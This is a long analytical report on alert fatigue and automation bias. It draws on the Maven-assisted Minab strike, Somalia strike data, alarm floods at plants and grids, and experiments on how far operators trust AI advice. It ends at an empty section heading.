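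Some Central Command staff had also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to the September report. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Palantir may be right about who was responsible, but if users believed the software checked the age of its data and it didn't, neither the software nor the users were checking it.

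However, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If the staff who expected a flag were using the same platform, it is odd that they didn't see one. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or to different people. Whether warnings were ignored or missing matters because the first problem calls for a hard block, like the ones that stopped some of Citigroup's orders, and the second calls for a new check in the software.

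A simple check of each record's date could have caught the old entry for the school, but it could not have found the analyst's note because that was in an unconnected system. Grid solvers are also vulnerable to out-of-date data.

Human approval was also a weaker safeguard than it might seem. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. A second reviewer who reads the same outdated record will make the same mistake, however long the review takes. An independent check needs a different source of information, such as a recent picture or a specialist who looks for civilians.

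AI's role remains disputed. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The outdated record was years old, and a slower, manual process could have led to the same strike. The case against the software is that it recommended the site, some staff trusted it to do checks it apparently did not do, and the speed of the campaign may have discouraged them from checking themselves. Relying on a tool to notice problems is a form of automation bias, which researchers have also produced in laboratory experiments. All of this fits the view that a human mistake came first and the way people used Maven removed chances to correct it. But most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to a contractor or away from one.

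### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One mistaken strike can't show whether AI makes targeting worse on the whole. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to look at a longer record. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reportedly arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version that The Intercept co-published:

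| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from about 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, an increase small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

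Maven could have contributed to both increases. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, and its early models were poor. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first generation detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures aren't specific to Somalia, where the developers had collected much of their training footage.

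However, the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) had earlier attributed a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules without mentioning Maven. The looser rules would account for more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven.

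A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of two changes that happened together. It also can't show that Maven was harmless or helpful, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the new rules without it. The counts are minimums that depend on how thoroughly local people and journalists reported each strike. The analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that the public record contains no evidence of the reduction in civilian harm that the technology's advocates have promised. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no figures.

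A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country, under the same rules and against similar targets. But the military rarely discloses which strikes used the software. One exception came after strikes in Iraq in 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes.

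Even a classified comparison would help the military if someone collected the results. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

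## Why do operators stop responding to alerts?

Operators stop responding to alerts partly because they learn from experience that most lead nowhere. Alert fatigue is this decline in response after many false, trivial or repeated alerts. It starts because even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Alert fatigue, carelessness or both may explain why Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings and why officials reportedly ignored prompts to re-check old intelligence before the Minab strike.

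### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are true is their positive predictive value (PPV). Let b be the share of checks in which there really is a fault, h the share of faults that the detector catches, and f the share of healthy checks that set it off by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

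Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and gives 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 healthy checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, are true.

Catching the last fault would hardly raise the share of alerts that are true. To make half of them true, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. They could do that by adding a second detector of the same quality and alerting operators only when both detect a fault, since about 49% of those alerts would be true. But this works only if the detectors make mistakes independently, which they don't when both read the same broken sensor.

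Engineers can also raise the threshold at which the detector sounds. The table shows the results for the same million checks if healthy and faulty readings each follow a bell curve. Thresholds are measured in standard deviations above the average healthy reading.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed faults | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 5 | 7% |
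| 3.5 | 233 | 12 | 27% |
| 4.0 | 32 | 26 | 70% |

The highest threshold removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but it misses about a quarter of the faults. Designers of safety equipment usually prefer a low threshold, because a missed fault can be a disaster and a false alarm only wastes time. That reasoning holds only if operators keep responding however many false alarms they get.

### The cry-wolf effect

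In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how far people keep responding to alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked about six containers of product a minute. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and they could not check whether the alarm was true.

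Every student had the same detector, which caught 80% of bad containers and gave false alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the proportion of containers that were bad. As a result, the share of alarms that were correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 10% in one group and 90% in another.

By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time were responding to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 showed the cry-wolf effect, ignoring more than nine alarms in ten. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, and three responded to practically every one.

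Responding to only some alarms can be a form of probability matching, in which people respond about as often as the alarms are true. It's a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether.

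In the experiment, participants lost two points for ignoring a true alarm and two for responding to a false one. In a control room, missing a fault is much worse than checking an alert. If it is 200 times as bad, it is worth checking any alert with a PPV above 0.5%, including every alert from the 1% detector.

Operators may not have time to investigate every alarm. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Topic 3 Stage 5 Control Room of the Future*, tracked the eye movements of two operators in the training room of AEMO, Australia's electricity market operator. One operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, using the alarm list, the network diagram, the market display and SCADA. At that pace, an operator using a detector with a PPV of 1% would spend more than four hours checking alarms for each real fault.

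Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments, with another 200 people, in which participants could check an alarm against other data. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload changed how people responded. Showing the evidence next to the alert, so that a check takes ten seconds instead of two and a half minutes, may therefore help as much as a better detector.

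### Compliance and reliance

False alarms can also affect what operators do when there is no alarm. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, acting on an alert, from reliance, carrying on with other work when there is none. In his account, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults mainly reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the reading went out of range. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials.

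| | Time to respond to a true alarm | Agreed with true alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 seconds | 96% |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 100% |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 93% |

Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds to notice comparable faults, so an alarm that was correct 56% of the time made people slower than having no alarm, probably because they double-checked the gauge before pressing the key. An alarm that missed some faults did not have this effect, since it was always correct when it sounded.

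The false alarms also reduced reliance. Students in that group kept the target centred less well than those with a perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded in a trial. They seem to have been watching the gauge instead of leaving it to the alarm. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier used eye tracking to find the same shift of attention in simulated drone flights, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005).

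These figures come from groups of about eight students who saw a fault in half of all trials, so they are weak evidence about a night shift in which nothing happens. There is also evidence for low thresholds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on cockpit traffic alerts, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses hurt performance. Some false alarms are evidently tolerable, and the harm depends on how many there are and how easily people can check them.

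Relying too heavily on alerts is also dangerous. In the 2003 North American blackout, an alarm system had stopped working, so controllers saw no alarms and had no reason to look further.

Wickens and Dixon later pooled 20 studies of imperfect aids and found that, on average, people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all checks the aid gets right, including those where it doesn't sound, which is very different from PPV. The detector with a PPV of 1% is 99% reliable, and if one check in 10,000 involved a fault, a detector that never sounded would be 99.99% reliable. The 70% figure is therefore useful for aids that detect common events, such as suspicious items in luggage scans, but of little use for alarms for rare faults.

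### Alarm floods

Alarms can also overwhelm an operator even when all of them are true. The usual limits come from two process-industry documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, accepts an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running. The US standard ISA-18.2 has a similar target of about 150 a day. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

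These limits are rules of thumb, and an operator can fall behind well before the alarm rate officially counts as a flood. An operator who takes two and a half minutes to investigate each alarm can handle only four in ten minutes. Delays grow quickly as alarms approach that rate, as the queue calculation for operators shows.

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a far worse flood of alarms on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to steady it. The control system showed a vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. One of those pipes broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

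In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they split the alarms equally, each operator faced about 125 every ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate that now defines an alarm flood. Priorities were little help because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were high priority.

Many of these alarms correctly reported that something was outside its limits, so better detectors would not have solved the problem. The operators needed to notice that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's safety regulator, the control displays gave no adequate overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts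 to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The failure to shut down matters most for alarm design, since an operator who has been unable to keep up with alarms for hours has a good reason to stop the plant.

Grid operators can't shut down the grid to catch up on alarms. Kroposki mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or about 167 every ten minutes, though a control room may divide them among several people. Kelly (2024), in *Control Room of the Future*, counts 8.8 million raw alarm records at AEMO over two months in 2023, or about 100 a minute. Most came from communications equipment and other sources that operators don't need to see, and AEMO's software already hides many of them. To show a single operator only one alarm every ten minutes, the software would have to hide 999 of every 1,000 records.

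### Removing and hiding alarms

The oldest remedy is to rationalise the alarms. Engineers and operators review each alarm and ask what the operator should do when it sounds, how soon, and what happens if the operator doesn't act. If nobody can name an action, they remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry.

The published results are mostly counts of alarms. AVEVA's *Salt River Project achieves 44% fewer configured alarms*, a vendor's account of work at two US power stations, describes alarm floods so bad that the utility needed a dedicated alarm operator. Cutting the number of configured alarms does not necessarily reduce the number that sound, because some never sound and a few badly set ones often produce much of the noise. The number of alarms that operators receive would be a better measure, and how quickly they respond to the important ones would be better still.

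Chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit, are easy to reduce. For example, engineers can make an alarm sound at 420 kV and clear only below 418 kV, or make it wait until the reading has stayed high for 30 seconds. But waiting leaves the operator less time to act. In Spain, voltage rose for 57 seconds before the first large transformer tripped, so a 30-second delay would have taken up more than half of that time.

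Suppression hides an alarm only under certain conditions. For example, it can hide a pump's low-flow alarm while the pump is off for maintenance. This is safer than deleting the alarm, but the software has to recognise the condition correctly. At Milford Haven, hiding alarms based on the valve status that the control system indicated would have been dangerous.

Hiding a few true alerts can still be worthwhile if operators are already missing many. The first example had 99 true and 9,999 false alerts. If a filter hides 95% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones, about 500 false and 97 true alerts remain, and the PPV rises from 1% to 16%. If operators then respond to 90% of true alerts instead of 60%, they catch 87 faults instead of 59. These response rates are invented, and nobody can tell whether a real filter helps without measuring response rates before and after it is introduced.

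A colleague may still notice an alert that an operator ignored, because it stays on the screen, but an alert hidden by a filter may go unnoticed until the damage is obvious. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping hidden alerts in a searchable log and reviewing a sample. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers find no true alert among 3,000 hidden ones, the real rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a filter that hides 10,000 alerts a day would hide ten true ones.

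### Grouping alarms by cause

One broken power line can set off alarms for open circuit breakers, low voltages and overloads at several substations. Grouping software presents these alarms as a single incident, ideally with the original cause at the top. Unlike suppression, grouping can keep every alarm available under that incident.

Kelly describes a prototype that a team from AEMO, RMIT University and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) built for this purpose. They matched AEMO's alarms with the operators' incident logs and had operators label the alarms that belonged to real incidents. They then trained a small neural network on 3,271 labelled records to recognise these alarms from details such as location, equipment and priority. For each alarm it flags, the tool finds the most similar past incident in less than a second. It also shows whether there was a planned outage,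 because operators don't need to diagnose a breaker that opened on schedule.

The network classified about 93% of the 82 test records correctly. Labelling every record "no incident" would have scored 80%, because 66 of them were not part of an incident. The network made about six mistakes. If all six were missed incident alarms, it missed more than a third of the 16 in the test. If all six were routine alarms flagged as incidents, its false alarm rate was 9%, or about 900 wrong flags in every 10,000 routine alarms. Kelly acknowledges that the sample is small, and AEMO had not put the tool into real-time use.

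To label incidents, the team first searched for sudden increases in alarms, but some major incidents caused no large increase. On 8 June 2023, for example, AEMO logged a failure of a kind it doesn't normally prepare for, and the alarm count barely changed. Software that sorts incidents by number of alarms would have ranked it near the bottom. A safer design would also use the electrical model of the grid, so that one alarm from a critical line could outrank 50 from a faulty communications link.

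### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely or how serious a problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Suppose scores above 4.0 produce a red alert and scores between 2.3 and 4.0 an amber one. According to the threshold table, operators would get about 106 red alerts in a million checks, 70% of them true, and could reasonably respond to every one.

They also get nearly 10,000 amber alerts, only about 25 of which (one in 400) are true. Operators will soon learn to ignore amber, and will then miss a quarter of all faults, just as if the engineers had set the threshold at 4.0. Grading doesn't make weak evidence stronger, but it helps if someone else checks the amber alerts, or if operators look at them only when another sign also suggests a fault. The 2007 cockpit paper had already called for more research on the benefits of graded alerts.

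High-priority alarms must also stay rare. The usual guidance for process plants is to give about 5% of alarms high priority and about 80% low priority, nearly the reverse of the split at Milford Haven. Engineers can easily upset this balance by each rating their own equipment as critical, so one group needs to assign priorities for the whole control room.

### Sorting alarms with AI

Language models have made it easier to explain a group of alarms in plain words. SEA-IT, the alarm tool from the laboratory that developed eGridGPT, adds priorities, locations and the time available for action to SCADA alarms. In Kroposki's example, an operator notices a grid disturbance and has the tool check the alarms and run simulations. The tool finds that many substations have stopped sending measurements and suggests restarting the communications link before moving on to overloaded lines and falling frequency.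 It also warns that demand may rise in two hours and brings up the relevant emergency procedure.

That would help a great deal if the diagnosis were right. But if the substations had lost power, an operator who treated the missing measurements as a communications fault would lose valuable minutes. Neither Kroposki nor Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, reports how often the tool ranks alarms correctly or whether operators respond faster with it. Choi lists some obstacles to finding this out. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data from AI developers, and the extreme events that matter most may be absent from the training data.

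EPRI (2026) offers a similar tool called aLLarMa, which anyone can try online. An operator can ask it in plain English for voltage alarms, chattering alarms or the number of alarms per hour. The last two help with rationalising an alarm system as well as with emergencies. EPRI lists faster decisions and better triage among the tool's benefits but gives no measurements of either.

EPRI also says that keeping the operational data separate from the language model eliminates hallucinations. This keeps the model from inventing alarm records, but it can still misunderstand the question. Kelly describes an earlier prototype in which the model turned each question into a database query and then put the result into words. It answered accurately when a question matched a query the team had prepared, but Kelly warned that free-form questions would not be answered accurately. Models have improved greatly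 since 2024, so a new test might go much better. It should include questions whose correct answer is a single alarm among thousands.

Cybersecurity has the same problem on a larger scale. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day, about one every 19 seconds, and ignored 67% of them. It also cites studies with false positive rates of up to 99% and, elsewhere, up to 80%. These figures are second-hand and come from different studies, so we can't tell from them how many of the ignored alerts were real attacks.

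One group of researchers proposes giving AI more independence on routine alerts and less on critical ones, across five levels from manual to fully autonomous. They tested this with a ChatGPT-based assistant in a simulated network and report a lower workload for analysts. A simulation is useful for counting wrongly dismissed alerts, since the organisers know which attacks are real, but less useful for showing what tired analysts will miss after months of using the tool.

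A wrongly dismissed alert also has different consequences in each field. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM report that organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. An attacker the software misses may do enormous harm over those months, but analysts can still find the traces a day later. A grid operator may have only minutes to act. AI sorting that is good enough for a security team may therefore be too unreliable for deciding which grid alarms to hide, though it could still be useful for ranking them.

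### How little comes from real control rooms

The evidence on alert fatigue is better for hospitals than for power grids. In 2015 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported on video recordings of nurses responding to real alarms at a US children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond when their patients' monitors had, in the previous two hours, produced more alarms that needed no action. They may instead have been slower because they were busier at those times.

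Grid research offers little comparable evidence. Goodwin and colleagues note that few studies have examined control-room operators' mental workload and situational awareness, and their own detailed eye tracking covered two people in training exercises. The Australian programme's control-room topic made no progress in 2024/25, according to CSIRO, the national science agency that runs the programme.

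In finance and defence, the public evidence comes mostly from investigations of failures. The Citigroup case shows that one trader overrode hundreds of warnings in one morning, but it does not show how often traders at other banks override warnings or how many of those warnings matter. Financial firms' systems log every alert and click, so the firms could calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) and response time for each type of alert without running an experiment. Armed forces could do the same for warnings that intelligence is out of date, if someone later checked which warnings were right.

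## Do operators trust AI advice as much as it deserves?

Operators often trust AI advice more or less than it deserves. Their trust is calibrated when they rely on a tool as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. Overreliance, or automation bias, leads them to accept bad advice or overlook problems the tool didn't flag, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Operators may also ignore good advice, which researchers call neglect, disuse or algorithm aversion.

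Neglecting a system's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy investigation's narrower finding was that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, a crew under great stress acted on a belief that the system contradicted.

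### How to measure both errors

To measure calibration, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right, as well as whether the operator followed it. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice 100 times and is right 90 times:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | 80 | 6 (overreliance) |
| Operator overrode it | 10 (neglect) | 4 |

This operator followed 60% of the wrong advice and overrode 11% of the right advice. These numbers are invented, but experiments sort decisions into the same four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people judging used-car prices with AI advice, calls following wrong advice "detrimental adherence" and overriding right advice "detrimental override".

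Counting only how often the operator follows advice can be very misleading. Here the operator followed the tool's advice 86 times out of 100, close to the 90 times it was right, but still accepted most of its mistakes.

Less overreliance isn't always better, either. Overriding wrong yes-or-no advice gives the right answer, so this operator was right 84 times. Always following the tool would have given 90 right answers. The operator's checking prevented four bad acceptances but caused ten bad rejections, so it was worthwhile only if a bad acceptance does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a bad rejection. On a power grid it often will, since a wrong switching action can overload a line, while rejecting a good one may only mean looking for another.

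An operator who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer alone. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they change it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this method to count how often people switched to a correct AI answer after seeing predictions from several AI systems.

### What grid operators say about their tools

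Questionnaires measure stated trust, which may differ from what people do. One of the few published evaluations with real grid operators covers TenneT's GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, though two operators asked a question about the substation drawings and two others needed help more often. The remaining four needed no help.

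| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators tested |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Stated trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The researchers chose two of the last three operators because they had done very well on the tasks, and the third because they had done less well. Even so, a workload of zero is hard to take at face value. The three did a few tasks at their own pace, and the researchers acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give different results. The trust score also covers several attitudes. As a group, the operators were positive about AI's potential to support their work but neutral about relying on it.

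The AI never gave poor advice in this test, so the test didn't cover the right-hand column of the first table and can't show whether the operators relied on the tool too much. An operator who would accept every bad plan could have scored as well as one who would catch them all. Viebahn and colleagues suggest including worse advice in future tests.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, compared stated trust with behaviour in only one participant. In a replica control room at PNNL, the participant resolved seven simulated grid problems with and without ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends remedies. In five of the seven problems, the participant's average trust in ACAT was 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures.

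The participant often ignored ACAT, and had good reasons. ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, although the participant solved every problem without doing so. It also identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name. The participant said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. Four problems took 19% to 96% longer with ACAT than on the first attempt without it, and two took less time. These figures exclude one problem that the participant solved from memory.

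Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped with some problems even though the participant didn't trust it. In one example, a score for how much the participant had to change on the grid fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it. But the participant had already solved that problem once, and a repeat without ACAT also lowered the score, to 285. Practice may explain much of the improvement, and if so, the participant's low trust was roughly justified.

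The participant's confidence in their own judgment was not always justified. On one problem, they found a complete solution on the practice display but left out a step on the simulated live system because they were confident it was unnecessary, and some equipment stayed outside its limits.

Air traffic controllers think about trust in more detail than a single score can express. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers and instructors, describes "trust contours", in which controllers adjust their trust to local conditions as they gain experience, share that experience with colleagues, and learn workarounds for a tool's weak points. A grid operator might likewise rely on a tool for summer overloads but not during a storm. An average score of 69 would hide that difference, even if the operator were right to trust the tool in one case and not the other.

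More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a €4 million EU project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027 and includes TenneT and RTE as partners. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring trust and workload, according to its public EU record, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) describes a plan to combine the software components at RTE in April 2026.

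The project has published much more about algorithms than about operators. In the publication list on CORDIS, the GridOptions evaluation appears to be the only test with control-room staff. A 2026 railway pilot by Ließner, Renold and colleagues cleared every simulated traffic jam but included no user studies (*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*).

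### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments on overreliance have to include wrong advice, and most of them use members of the public instead of operators. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, then gave an answer. They usually then saw advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

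People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

However, the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how easily the advice persuaded people, not how often it misled them. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

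Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
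| Changed answer when told testing was still under way | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI but behaved differently, which is a good reason not to use a questionnaire in place of a behavioural test. Despite their similar overall trust scores, the groups also differed on whether AI is more accurate than people. More of the public agreed than disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

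Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who know the answer need advice less, whatever they think of AI. The surveys were also three years apart. The advice was right equally often whether or not the adviser was described as "extensively tested", so paying attention to that description was sensible but could not make the cadets more accurate.

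In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. If that 9% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, they followed wrong advice closer to 18% of the times they received it, because the advice was wrong in about half of those trials.

### Experts and time pressure

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that experts often discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones. In one of the studies it cites, experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to misdiagnose patients. So a safeguard that helps a trainee controller, such as a warning to be sceptical of the software, could make a veteran's decisions worse.

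Time pressure seems to make people rely more on advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* and the earlier survey, the harder rounds both shortened the time and hid parts of the aircraft, so neither study can isolate the effect of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, compared AI advice with and without time pressure for the same 28 participants. Without time pressure, they moved 0.48 of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, and with it they moved 0.54 of the way. Someone who first estimated 20% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would therefore end up at about 39% without time pressure and 42% with it.

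That shift is modest, and whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the AI is right. Participants who were more confident before seeing the advice relied on it slightly less. Pathologists' work differs from that of control-room operators, who may be under pressure for hours, amid alarms and phone calls.

### When a person makes the result worse

A person using a good AI tool can be less accurate than the tool alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

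The 2x2 table helps to explain the losses. Let r be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice the operator overrides, and b the share of wrong advice the operator overrides. With yes-or-no advice, the operator improves on the tool's accuracy only if

(1 − r) × b > r × a, or b / a > r / (1 − r)

If the tool is right 70% of the time, the operator's overrides improve accuracy only if the operator is more than 2.3 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 97% it is about 32. An operator who catches 80% of a 97% reliable tool's errors would still reduce overall accuracy if they also overrode more than 2.5% of its correct advice.

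This doesn't justify removing the operator from a control room. If one kind of error is ten times as harmful as the other, the required ratio at 97% falls from 32 to about 3. Operators can also have information the tool lacks, and they often have more than two choices. But as tools improve, operators have to become much more selective about overriding them, and a general instruction to be careful doesn't teach them how.

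### Do explanations help?

An explanation is useful if it makes AI advice easier to check. Otherwise it may only make the advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze.

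A grid operator could check a proposed switching plan against a list of the line loadings it would produce, ideally calculated by a separate solver. A fluent paragraph about why the plan is sensible takes time to read and gives the operator little to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that designs work best when they encourage people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

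### Confidence displays

People can respond differently to advice when software shows how confident it is. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people followed a model more when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. Their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because people need information the model lacks in order to correct it. The West Point cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for the "extensively tested" adviser, while the comparison group barely reacted to the description.

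A good confidence display could save operators a lot of checking time. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and is right 90 times. It marks 80 as high confidence, of which 98% are right, and 20 as low confidence, of which 58% are right. An operator who checks only the low-confidence recommendations will see 8.4 of the 10 errors on average. At three minutes per check, this takes one hour, compared with five hours to check all 100.

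The figures are invented, and the saving depends on the displayed confidence matching the real error rate. A model running on stale data may show high confidence in a wrong answer. AI4REALNET is developing a separate method for predicting when a grid agent will fail, which could help if it uses different information from the agent.

The software can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* raises the possibility that this would make people who see themselves as experts more willing to accept the remaining advice. It also notes that without timely feedback, users can't tell whether the withheld advice would have helped. An operator who gets no advice during an emergency has to work out a response from the beginning, with less time left.

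### Several options instead of one

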